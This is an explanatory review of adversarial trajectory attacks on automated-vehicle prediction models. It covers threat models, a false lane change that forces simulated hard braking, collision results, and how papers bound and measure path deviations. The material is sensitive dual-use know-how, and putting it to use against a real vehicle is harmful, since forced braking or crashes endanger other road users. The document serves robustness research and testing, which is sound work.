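# Physical plausibility of adversarial trajectories in automated driving: deviation bounds, naturalness and detectability

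## How a driven path can mislead an automated vehicle

An adversarial trajectory is a path, driven or apparently driven by a road user, that is designed to make a nearby automated vehicle (AV) wrongly forecast where that road user will go next. For example, a car that keeps to its lane but drifts a few tens of centimetres at chosen moments can make the AV forecast a lane change that never comes, and the AV may brake for it. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first attack of this kind that took real-world constraints into account. Any forecast goes wrong if its input is absurd enough, so researchers allow only paths that stay near an ordinary trajectory and that a real vehicle could drive. Without these restrictions, an attack result means little, because the wrong forecast may come from input that could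 never occur in traffic.

### From sensors to brakes

Engineers have traditionally built AV software as a chain of modules (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Perception detects other road users in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range finder) and estimates their positions and velocities. Tracking links these detections over time to give each nearby vehicle a list of past positions. Prediction extends that list several seconds into the future. Planning then picks a path for the AV that avoids the predicted positions, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

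According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), modules in this chain often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and errors accumulate from one stage to the next. With so little information, a planner has few ways to check a confident forecast that a car will cut in.

Newer systems separate their modules less sharply. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which a learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving. Waymo trains its components jointly but keeps some of the old structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part turns sensor data into objects and another forecasts the behaviour of other road users and generates the AV's own trajectory, which a separate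 onboard layer then checks. Forecasting is therefore still used in a large deployed fleet, whose cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). However, the attacks described below were tested on research models and one open-source driving system, so their results may not apply to either company's cars.

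### What a predictor takes in and gives out

The predictor is the model that makes the forecast, a list of future positions up to the forecast horizon. Its main input is the history window, which contains the most recent positions of each nearby road user, sampled at a fixed rate. Some predictors also use headings, speeds or a map. On the common benchmark nuScenes, a predictor receives four positions covering about two seconds and returns twelve covering the next six seconds, at a rate of two per second (2 Hz). Zhang and colleagues give the usual range as two to three seconds of history at 2 to 10 Hz. The predictor repeats the calculation at every time step, so consecutive history windows share most of their positions.

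Two measures of error recur throughout the literature. Let p₁, …, p_T be the predicted positions of a vehicle and s₁, …, s_T the positions it actually reaches. Then

- average displacement error: ADE = (1/T) · (‖p₁ − s₁‖ + … + ‖p_T − s_T‖)
- final displacement error: FDE = ‖p_T − s_T‖

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance in metres. ADE covers the whole forecast and FDE only its last point. Neither has a direction, and a forecast that runs two metres too far ahead scores the same as one that strays two metres into the next lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four directional errors (left, right, front and rear), each of which averages only the part of the error that points the given way.

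ADE values from different papers are hard to compare. Some predictors return several possible futures, and researchers score them differently. Zhang and colleagues used the most probable future. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) averages over 100 sampled futures, while *STEP*, a benchmarking framework (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), reports the best of six, which is much more lenient. The prediction horizon matters even more. On unaltered nuScenes data, Trajectron++ has an ADE of 2.69 m over six seconds in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and of 0.115 m over 1.2 seconds in those by Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, which covered a single type of manoeuvre.

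Five predictors appear again and again:

- Trajectron++ (2020) represents the scene as a graph of interacting road users, includes a model of vehicle motion, and returns several futures with probabilities. It can run with or without a map.
- GRIP++ (2019) takes in positions and headings, also uses a graph, and returns a single future.
- FQA (2020) takes in positions only and depends mainly on the last two of them.
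- AgentFormer (2021) uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to let one road user's state at one time affect another's at a later time.
- ADAPT, from Aydemir, Akan and Güney's *ADAPT* (2023), forecasts all road users in a scene jointly.

The datasets differ in what they record and how finely they sample it. The settings below come from Zhang and colleagues for the first three datasets, from Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues for L-GAP, and from Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues for rounD.

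| Dataset | Content | Sampling | History window | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | City driving, with maps | 2 Hz | 4 positions | 12 positions |
| Apolloscape | City driving | 2 Hz | 6 positions | 6 positions |
| NGSIM | Highway driving | 5 Hz | 15 positions | 25 positions |
| L-GAP | Left turns across an oncoming AV, by 16 people in a driving simulator | 10 Hz | 12 positions | 12 positions |
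| rounD | German roundabouts, filmed from drones | 4 Hz | 4.5 seconds | 6 seconds |

### Small changes, chosen for the worst effect

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model's output badly wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation. Random noise of the same size usually does far less harm, because it isn't chosen to cause an error. For a predictor, the input is the history window of one vehicle, and the perturbation shifts each position in it slightly.

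The usual way to find a strong perturbation is projected gradient descent, which alternates two steps. Write δ for the perturbation, E(δ) for the prediction error it causes, and C for the set of perturbations that the researcher allows. The first step computes the gradient of E, which is the direction in which a small change of δ raises the error fastest, and moves a short distance α that way to give δ′ = δ + α∇E(δ). The result may lie outside C, for instance because one position has moved too far, so the second step, the projection, replaces δ′ with the nearest member of C. (The method is called "descent" because textbooks minimise a loss, which here is −E.) Zhang and colleagues used a simpler second step and shrank the whole perturbation by a common factor until it met every constraint. They repeated the cycle up to 100 times and kept the best perturbation. Because the search is limited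 only by C, the realism of the result depends on how well C describes real driving. C will include paths that no car can follow if it limits only distance, and if it is too tight the search will miss weaknesses that a real driver could trigger.

### The attacker on the road

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker controls an ordinary vehicle near the AV and does not tamper with the AV's sensors or computers. The attacker picks a period a few seconds ahead and forecasts how the other road users will move during it, since the predictor also uses their positions. The attacker then computes an adversarial trajectory for the attacking vehicle and follows it exactly, possibly using software to drive.

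An attack loses little strength when the attacker has to forecast the surrounding traffic. In 75 Apolloscape scenes, attacks on GRIP++ that relied on forecasts of the other vehicles caused 95% as much prediction error as attacks that used the vehicles' true movements, because the prediction depends mostly on the attacking vehicle's own path. It is less certain that an attacker could drive the computed path exactly, because the main experiments in this literature edit recorded positions and pass them straight to the predictor. On a road, the attacking vehicle would follow the path with some error, and the AV would add more error when measuring the vehicle's motion.

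Attacks differ in what the attacker is assumed to know about the predictor. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the predictor's parameters and can compute gradients. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses this setting, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Zhang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far, and obtained errors close to those of the white-box attack. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes or no to whether the forecast error exceeded a set amount, with 1,000 queries per scene.

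An outside attacker may not be able to get even that from a commercial AV, which does not normally report its forecasts to other drivers. A more practical approach is to compute the path on a predictor the attacker has and hope that it also works on the AV's. When Zhang and colleagues transferred perturbations between FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, about 90% still raised the error, but by widely varying amounts. Perturbations computed on the two simpler models caused only about 16% as much error on Trajectron++ as on the model they came from.

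Better-known attacks on AVs make the vehicle misperceive its surroundings. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) surveys many of them, including altered pixel values, adversarial patches and false sensor signals. In a driven attack, every sensor can measure the other car's position correctly, and the AV errs only when it predicts where that car will go next. Agreement between camera and lidar offers no protection, because both record a real movement.

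The inputs also differ in how freely an attacker can change them. A camera image contains millions of values, and an attacker can change one pixel without affecting its neighbour. A history window on nuScenes holds only four positions, or eight numbers, and physics limits how each position can follow from the last. If an attacker shifts one position forward by 10 cm and leaves the others alone, the implied acceleration at 10 Hz changes by 20 m/s² at that moment and by 10 m/s² in the opposite direction on either side of it. A sports car braking hard reaches roughly 10 m/s². At 2 Hz, the same shift changes the implied acceleration by less than 1 m/s². Depending on the sampling rate, a small shift in position may therefore imply a physically impossible movement.

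### The false lane change

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the danger with a scene from Apolloscape and the predictor GRIP++. The attacking vehicle drives straight on, alongside the AV. For the unaltered path the forecast is accurate, with an average leftward error of 0.18 m. The attack then searches for the perturbation that shifts the forecasts furthest to the left, towards the AV's lane, under a deviation bound that keeps every altered position within 0.5 m of the original (their default was 1 m). The effect has to last three seconds, so at 2 Hz a single path of eleven altered positions must distort six consecutive forecasts made from overlapping history windows.

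The average leftward error rises to 1.27 m, about seven times its former value. During the first three time steps, the forecast path crosses the AV's upcoming path, as it would if the other car were changing lanes. Under planning rules like those in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the AV yields by stopping short of the crossing point. Stopping in so little room requires a deceleration of 12 m/s², which is about 1.2 times gravity and exceeds the software's configured maximum for normal driving. The driver behind the AV is the person most likely to be harmed.

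The figure of 12 m/s² is the braking required under the planning rules and was not measured on a real car. The case is also favourable to the attacker. Across the three-second attacks on Apolloscape, the sideways error averaged 0.95 m, and 22% of the directional errors exceeded 1.85 m, the half lane width that Zhang and colleagues took as the threshold for a probable effect on the AV's driving. The false lane change stays below that threshold and still provokes hard braking, because the planner responds to paths crossing at a particular moment, which an average over several seconds can miss.

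In a second scene, the attacking vehicle actually moves into the AV's lane, but its altered path hides the manoeuvre, so the AV receives the signal of the lane change 2.5 seconds late. In a third, a car about ten metres ahead varies its speed slightly, and the predictor wrongly forecasts braking. The average rearward error grows from 0.22 m to 2.99 m.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the false lane change on a complete driving system, Baidu Apollo 6.0, in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo's predictor used two seconds of history sampled at 10 Hz, a much higher rate than Apolloscape's. The simulated AV braked for a lane change that did not happen. This is stronger evidence than an error score because the planner acted on the wrong forecast, but it still comes from a simulation.

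Cao and colleagues attacked predictions in nuScenes scenes while a simulated AV replanned its route every half second. The AV collided in 12 of 150 scenes when it used a rule-based planner, and in 7 of 150 when it used a planner that optimises its path over a short horizon. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, whereas attentive drivers might have avoided some of these crashes.

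These results all date from 2022 and concern predictors of that time. The test models have changed slowly since, and Li, Yan and colleagues still used Trajectron++ and GRIP++ in 2026. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues tested newer predictors on rounD and found large differences between them. With perturbations of up to one metre, the error of Wayformer, a transformer-based predictor, rose from 1.36 m to 10.23 m, while ADAPT's rose from 1.74 m to 2.32 m.

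## Four reasons for limiting an adversarial trajectory

An error of ten metres looks like a serious fault in a predictor, but how serious depends on the altered path that caused it. Researchers limit these paths for four reasons:

- Execution: a real car must be able to drive the path, or nobody can carry out the attack.
- Meaning: the path must show the same behaviour as the original. If the driver now behaves differently, a different forecast may be correct.
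- Stealth: the path must not look so odd that the AV, or a person, recognises it as an attack.
- Test value: the path must resemble something that an AV could meet, because a failure on impossible input is weak evidence about safety on the road.

Most papers give several of these reasons and use one limit to satisfy them all. This works only when the reasons require the same limit, and often they don't.

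### How three papers justify their limits

Zhang and colleagues group their requirements under the word "naturalness". They ask for paths that the attacker's car can reproduce (execution) and that "cannot be easily classified as anomaly by AVs" (stealth). They also want "normal driving behavior instead of ruthless driving" (meaning), and rely on their deviation bound of one metre to secure it. They describe the same bound as "a parameter for tuning the stealth level of the attack", so they use one number for both meaning and stealth. They base the attack's test value on their results. Since a car can drive the paths, and a few ordinary drivers produce similar ones, they regard the attack as a way to find "the worst but realistic cases of prediction".

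Cao and colleagues separate execution from meaning more clearly. They require that a vehicle can drive the path and, separately, that the path stays close to the original. After a large alteration, they argue, nobody can tell whether the forecast changed because the predictor is weak or because of "more fundamental changes to the meaning of the history". They also give a practical argument for realism. A predictor they trained on Zhang and colleagues' attack did worse than one trained on their own paths, possibly because the first set of paths was unrealistic. However, they do not apply the distinction between execution and meaning consistently. In the text they describe a turn of nearly 90 degrees within a short distance as dynamically feasible, but in the caption of the accompanying figure they give a sharp turn as their example of an infeasible path.

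Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) take feasibility to mean that someone could reproduce the attack on a road. They give two further reasons why paths should follow traffic norms. A trivial check would expose an attack that broke them, and an evaluation based on such an attack would mean little. They apply the second reason to the future part of the path as well. ADE compares the forecast with the car's recorded future. If the altered past makes that future impossible, the recorded future "no longer has any connection to the perturbed past", and ADE measures nothing useful. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) repeats this criticism of earlier attacks.

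### Four cases that separate the reasons

Suppose a car drives straight on, its position is recorded at 10 Hz, and a researcher shifts successive positions alternately 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right. No position is more than 10 cm from the original, and the car is still plainly driving straight on, but the implied sideways acceleration is (0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.1² = 40 m/s². This is about four times gravity and far beyond what any road car can achieve. Published attacks contain similar paths. In one position-based attack that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues tested, the average displacement was only 12 cm, but the average acceleration rose from 0.5 to 37 m/s².

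Such a zigzag path preserves the trajectory's meaning but cannot be driven. Its value as a test is less clear, because predictors receive measured positions, which contain noise. The recordings in L-GAP were noisy enough that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues smoothed them before use. A failure on the zigzag may therefore show that the predictor is sensitive to measurement noise, although no driver could cause that failure by steering.

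Reckless driving is the opposite case. Cao and colleagues show a scene from STRIVE, a program that generates accident-prone traffic scenarios, in which a vehicle drives on the wrong side of the road to hit the AV. They call this unlikely in the real world, but any car can do it. The vehicle's behaviour has changed, so a predictor that forecasts a head-on approach here is right, however far its forecast lies from the path in the original recording.

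A scene can be both dangerous and plausible. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 30 licensed drivers rated a set of generated scenarios 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. A rule against dangerous scenes would have excluded these scenarios even though the drivers found them highly plausible.

A path can also look normal and still commit the car to a different manoeuvre. Suppose a recorded car is travelling at 5 m/s, 2 m before a stop line, when the history window ends. It then stops at the line, which takes a deceleration of v²/2d = 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 m/s². This is hard braking, but possible. If an attack adds a gentle 1.35 m/s² of acceleration over the last 1.2 seconds of that window, the car ends up 0.97 m further forward, within a bound of one metre, and 1.6 m/s faster. To stop at the line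 it would now need to brake at about 21 m/s², more than twice gravity, which no road car can do.

A predictor that forecasts that the car will cross the line is correct, but ADE counts the forecast as an error because the recorded car stopped. The argument from meaning gives a reason to exclude this path, while the arguments from execution and stealth do not. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues make the same point using a left turn that the altered car can no longer complete.

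Finally, a lost driver may repeatedly slow down to read street signs and speed up again. This driving is legal, and the car keeps to its lane and route, but it resembles an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial trajectories often change speed or acceleration, and that a small fraction of normal trajectories do the same and are indistinguishable from them. A researcher who discards every suspicious-looking trajectory for the sake of stealth will discard this one too, even though it is a useful test because AVs have to cope with lost drivers.

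### Attacks that must exist as real objects

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in malware detection. A program that classifies Android apps works on a list of features extracted from each app. An attacker can calculate a list that would fool the classifier but still have no working app that produces it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out general conditions for such attacks and distinguishes the feature space, which contains the model's numerical inputs, from the problem space, which contains the real objects.

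Let x = φ(z), where z is the real object, x is the model's input, and φ is the process that turns z into x. In driving, z is the drive, φ is the AV's sensing and tracking, and x is the history window. Pierazzi and colleagues place four conditions on T, the attacker's change to z.

| Condition | What it requires | Counterpart in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | Steering, braking and accelerating within the car's limits |
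| Preserved semantics | The original and the altered object pass the same tests of what they do | The car completes the same manoeuvre |
| Plausibility | The altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | Other drivers, or someone reviewing a video, see normal driving |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic processing A, applied before the model, leaves the altered object as it is: A(T(z)) = T(z) | The change survives the AV's filtering and smoothing |

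Available transformations correspond to execution, and preserved semantics to meaning. Stealth has no single counterpart, because people and filters detect different things. A person might overlook a 10 cm zigzag that a simple acceleration check would catch. Robustness to preprocessing covers more than stealth, because smoothing can remove an attack's effect without anyone detecting the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues note that plausibility is hard to verify automatically and often requires human judges. Research on trajectories has rarely used human judges. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of their adversarial trajectories to five licensed drivers, who judged that 2.2 of them on average broke traffic rules. This is a useful check on legality, but a lost driver can obey every rule and still look strange.

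Pierazzi and colleagues also proved how attacks in the two spaces are related. Let Ω be the set of limits that a researcher places on the perturbation δ. A real attack can exist only if some δ within Ω fools the model. Such a δ guarantees a real attack if the attacker can realise every δ that Ω allows. Otherwise, there may be no real object whose features are x + δ. A limit on distance alone doesn't ensure that every δ can be realised, since it allows the zigzag.

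When the attacker can't realise δ exactly, the model receives x + δ + η instead. Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features, the extra changes that come with making the object real. A car that must be 30 cm further left at one moment has to start drifting left beforehand and needs time to return, so the neighbouring positions shift as well. These shifts can strengthen or weaken a given attack, but if δ was the strongest perturbation within Ω, the drivable version can't be stronger. Errors obtained under loose limits are therefore best read as an upper bound on the errors a driver could cause, provided that the search found the strongest perturbation.

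Driving is an easier case than malware in one respect. Simple equations connect a car's acceleration and steering to its path, so researchers can search among drivable paths from the start. Malware researchers generally have no formula for turning a list of features back into a working app.

The table omits test value because Pierazzi and colleagues describe what an attacker needs, while test value depends on what a tester wants to learn. Engineers who test automated driving are concerned about test value too. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, one participant warned that critical scenarios made by optimisation or AI can be unrepresentative of actual driving, and the study concludes that practitioners lack reliable ways to judge realism. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*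 (2026) adds that a scenario can look realistic but be useless for industrial testing because no vehicle could execute it.

### The rules of the game

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask a more basic question: why should an attacker obey the researcher's limits at all? They argue that most papers on defences had studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. To make the rules explicit, they distinguish five sets of inputs that an attacker might be free to use:

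- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an original and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an original and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. In driving, the content would be the manoeuvre.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may create anything that looks real, with no original to stay close to. In driving, this would be any path that passes for normal.
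- Content-constrained input: the attacker may create anything that carries a certain payload, as a spam email must carry its advertisement. In driving, this might be any path that ends in the AV's lane.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may use anything.

Gilmer and colleagues treat physical constraints separately and allow them to apply to any of the five categories. This suits driving, because a car obeys the same physics whether or not its driver is trying to appear normal.

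Attacks on driving datasets start from a recorded trajectory and alter it. On the road, a driver chooses a path and the AV has no original to compare it with, so distance from the original is a poor measure of stealth. A jagged path 10 cm from the recording may look more unusual than a smooth one 80 cm away. The one-metre bound of Zhang and colleagues therefore contributes less to stealth than they suggest.

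The bound is more useful for preserving meaning. Gilmer and colleagues describe how researchers use closeness for "label propagation". If someone has labelled a picture as a cat, pictures very close to it can safely receive the same label. Similarly, a recording supplies the correct future for one past, and the deviation bound lets researchers use that future for similar pasts. The car at the stop line shows that this future can be wrong even when the pasts differ by less than a metre.

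A distance bound can also exclude changes that hardly matter. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but a large one by the usual mathematical measures. Similarly, if a car travelling at 15 m/s makes the same drive 0.2 seconds later, its position at each moment shifts by 3 m, three times Zhang and colleagues' default bound.

Gilmer and colleagues don't reject all research on small perturbations. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, adds that such work can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks. He and others introduced small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues write that by 2018 the best solutions seemed not to carry over.

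### An attacker who need not look normal

This leads to an objection to most of the limits. Physics restricts a real attacker, but the attacker doesn't have to drive normally. Someone who wants an AV to brake can cut in front of it. Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument about stop signs that researchers had altered so that a model would misread them. Altering a sign this way takes a lot of effort and expertise, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example.

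The objection is right about what attackers are free to do, but some would still prefer to look innocent. Someone who stages a rear-end collision for insurance money, for instance, needs the AV's video to show ordinary driving. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who prefers to look innocent can still use a cruder method if the subtle one fails.

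An experiment without these limits tests something other than prediction. When a car swerves at the AV, the AV may predict its path perfectly and still be unable to brake or steer away in time. The result then depends on the whole vehicle, and the natural comparison is with a good human driver in the same situation.

Regulators already compare automated vehicles with human drivers. UN Regulation 157 (reproduced by Lexploria) forbids an automated lane-keeping system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation includes models of human drivers to determine which situations are preventable, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected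 Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires them to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026).

A test of reckless driving also needs a limit, because a determined enough attacker can hit any car. The AV must have had a way to avoid the crash, so *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains its scenario generator to leave the AV at least one. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against the AV only if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. In their nuScenes tests, 88.7% of the crashes their method generated met this standard, about twice the share for the best earlier method they compared. The figure ranged from 79.7% to 97.1% depending on the driver model, so this limit also involves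 a debatable choice.

The reply limits what research on small deviations can show. An AV may have a predictor that withstands them and still handle a reckless driver badly, and it would be wrong to call such an AV secure. The attacker may not even need to alter a path. In what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. On the road, an attacker could improve the odds by picking situations in which predictors already perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that the ADE on unaltered Apolloscape trajectories was 31% higher in scenes with high acceleration, such as turns and stops, than in other scenes.

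Small deviations are still worth testing because they can isolate prediction errors that reckless driving would mask. Any competent driver brakes when a car cuts in, so the same response from an AV does not indicate a fault. If the AV brakes just as hard for a car that drifts half a metre but stays in its lane, its predictor has made an error that a careful human would probably not make, and an ordinary driver could trigger the same error by accident.

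## How far the path may stray: the deviation bound

To define the deviation bound exactly, let x(t) be the recorded position of the attacking vehicle at time step t, x̃(t) the altered position, and H the number of positions in the history window, with t = 0 as the present. The largest deviation is

D_max = max ‖x̃(t) − x(t)‖ over t = −H + 1, …, 0

and a deviation bound d_max requires that D_max ≤ d_max. The researcher sets d_max in advance, while D_max describes what a particular attack did. A single position determines D_max, so a path that strays 0.8 m once scores the same as one that strays 0.8 m throughout. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues therefore also report the mean deviation. In one of their position-based attacks, the largest deviation averaged 0.77 m and the mean deviation only 0.20 m.

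### Where the figure of one metre comes from

Zhang and colleagues based their bound on the width of a lane. In their datasets an urban lane is about 3.7 m wide and a car about 1.7 m, so a car in the centre of its lane has

(3.7 − 1.7) / 2 = 1.0 m

of free space on each side. If it moves further sideways than that, it crosses the line. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues assume a 3.5 m lane and the same car, which gives (3.5 − 1.7) / 2 = 0.9 m. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, repeat Zhang and colleagues' calculation for an attack that steers the forecast towards a path the attacker has chosen. Cao and colleagues also use 1 m but call it half the lane width, which would make the lane only 2 m wide. They probably meant half of the free space.

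The calculation assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane. If it drives 0.4 m left of centre, it has 0.6 m of space on that side, and a leftward shift of 1 m puts it 0.4 m into the next lane. The bound doesn't prevent this, because it limits distance from the recorded path, not from the centre of the lane.

Vehicle and lane widths also vary. A lorry 2.5 m wide has 0.6 m of space on each side in a 3.7 m lane, and a car 1.9 m wide has 0.55 m in a 3 m lane. A car moving sideways also points slightly away from the direction of the lane, so it takes up more width. At an angle of 3°, the corner of a car 4.5 m long and 1.7 m wide lies 0.97 m to the side of its centre, compared with 0.85 m when the car is straight.

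Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues apply their 0.9 m bound to left turns across an intersection, where lane markings usually stop. The bound still keeps the altered path near the recording there, but it no longer follows from lane width. Lane width also doesn't justify limiting movement along the road. The altered position can be anywhere within a circle around the recorded one, so the bound restricts a car that is slightly early or late as strictly as one that drifts towards the next lane.

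Researchers could instead require the car to stay in its lane. Tan and colleagues' general formulation gives each position its own set of permitted values, and they mention the lane as an example, but their experiments use the one-metre bound. A lane limit requires a map, and of the three datasets Zhang and colleagues used, only nuScenes has one.

Li, Yan and colleagues object that no fixed limit suits both highways and urban intersections. Their attack sets a target for the forecast error, such as an ADE of 3.5 m on Apolloscape, and searches for the smallest deviation that reaches it. They report deviations of 0.12 to 0.45 m and label them mean squared error, but a squared error would be in square metres, so it isn't clear what the figures measure. The figures are also averages, and the largest deviation on a path may be well above them, so they can't be compared directly with a one-metre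 bound.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues describe three ways to measure how far an altered path lies from the original:

- Same moment: the distance from each altered position to the original position at the same time, as in the definition of D_max.
- Nearest point: the distance from each altered position to the closest point anywhere on the original path, with straight lines joining the recorded positions.
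- Combination: the nearest-point distance for every position, and also the same-moment distance for the last one.

All three give the same result for a car that drifts 0.8 m to the left on a straight road without changing its forward speed. They differ when the timing changes. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s and the history window holds six positions at 2 Hz, as on Apolloscape. The bound is 1 m. Two altered drives stay exactly on the original line. In the first, the car brakes steadily at 0.5 m/s². In the second, it brakes at 2 m/s² for 0.75 seconds and then accelerates at 2 m/s² to catch up.

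| Time | Original position | Steady braking: distance behind | Braking and catching up: distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 0.06 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 0.25 m | 0.88 m |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 0.56 m | 1.13 m |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 1.00 m | 0.88 m |
| 2.5 s | 25 m | 1.56 m | 0.13 m |

The same-moment distance rules out both drives, although neither car has moved sideways. A car that brakes steadily for 2.5 seconds stays within 1 m only if its deceleration is at most 2 × 1 / 2.5² = 0.32 m/s², which is very gentle. The effect of the bound also depends on the length of the window. The first and last positions in an L-GAP window are only 1.1 seconds apart, so a bound of 0.9 m allows steady braking of up to 2 × 0.9 / 1.1² = 1.5 m/s². Although the two bounds are nearly equal, the shorter window allows almost five times as much deceleration.

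The nearest-point distance is zero throughout both drives, so a bound on it allows both. It would also allow the car to stop anywhere on its original path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues warn that this freedom can put a car in the wrong place at a critical moment, for example when it has to finish a left turn before an oncoming vehicle arrives. The measure also treats braking and accelerating differently if the original path ends at the last recorded position, because a car that has sped up will be beyond that point and its distance will no longer be zero.

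The combination rules out the steady braking, which leaves the car 1.56 m behind, but allows the drive in which the car catches up. That car finishes the window at 12 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The combination roughly fixes the car's final position but not its final speed, so the car may be unable to complete its original manoeuvre, like the one at the stop line.

Cao and colleagues tested a stricter version that fixes the car's whole final state, including its speed and heading, and alters only what came before. On nuScenes, this attack raised the ADE of AgentFormer with a map from 1.83 m to 2.23 m. When they instead fixed the state at the start of the window, the ADE rose to 3.39 m. Most of the attack's effect therefore depended on changing the car's position or motion at the moment of the forecast.

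They also compared finished paths by their Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people walking the two paths from start to finish without turning back. It allows differences in timing along the way but pairs the ends of the paths with each other. For continuous paths, it would be 1.56 m for the steady braking above and 0.13 m for the drive that catches up, so it would distinguish them, as the combination does. The average was 0.14 for Cao and colleagues' main attack and 0.25 for the dataset-bounded attack of Zhang and colleagues.

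### Three ways to enforce the bound

An attack will exceed the bound unless it is constrained. Zhang and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation Δ by a common factor θ, the largest value between 0 and 1 for which θΔ satisfies every constraint. If three positions deviate by 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 m and the bound is 1 m, then θ = 0.5 and the deviations become 0.15, 0.2 and 1.0 m. This keeps the path within the bound and preserves the shape of the perturbation, but one excessive deviation shrinks all the others.

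Tan and colleagues scale the deviation at each position by its own factor, so the same deviations become 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 m. For a distance bound alone, this is exactly the projection step in projected gradient descent. It preserves more of the attack's strength but changes the perturbation's shape, and may leave a kink that a car could follow only with strong acceleration.

A soft penalty discourages large deviations without forbidding them. Cao and colleagues add a term to the quantity that the search minimises. With r as the deviation divided by a tolerance of 1 m, the term is

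r − sigmoid(r) + 0.5

where sigmoid(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) rises smoothly from 0.5 at r = 0 towards 1. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier instead:

−ln(d_max − d)

where d is the deviation. This grows without limit as d approaches d_max. The table compares the two for a bound or tolerance of 1 m.

| Deviation | Soft penalty | Logarithmic barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 |
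| 0.5 m | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 m | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 m | 0.76 | 4.61 |
| 1.5 m | 1.18 | undefined |

The soft penalty on deviation does not change abruptly at 1 m. Cao and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, so increasing the deviation at a single position from 1 m to 2 m adds only about 0.09 to the total, whose main term is the average forecast error in metres. The attack therefore gains from a second metre of deviation if that metre adds more than about 9 cm of error. Cao and colleagues also set hard limits on acceleration and curvature, which may keep the path close in practice, but their 1 m figure is not a strict bound.

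The logarithmic barrier keeps the path within the bound if the search takes small enough steps. A large step could jump over the barrier to where the logarithm is undefined, so Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues halve any such step until the result lies inside the bound, then return to the normal step size in the next round. The barrier also pushes the path back well before it reaches the bound. Its slope is 1 / (d_max − d), which for a bound of 0.9 m is already 1.1 at zero deviation and reaches 10 at 0.8 m. The search settles where the gain in forecast error balances this push, so it doesn't use the full distance allowed.

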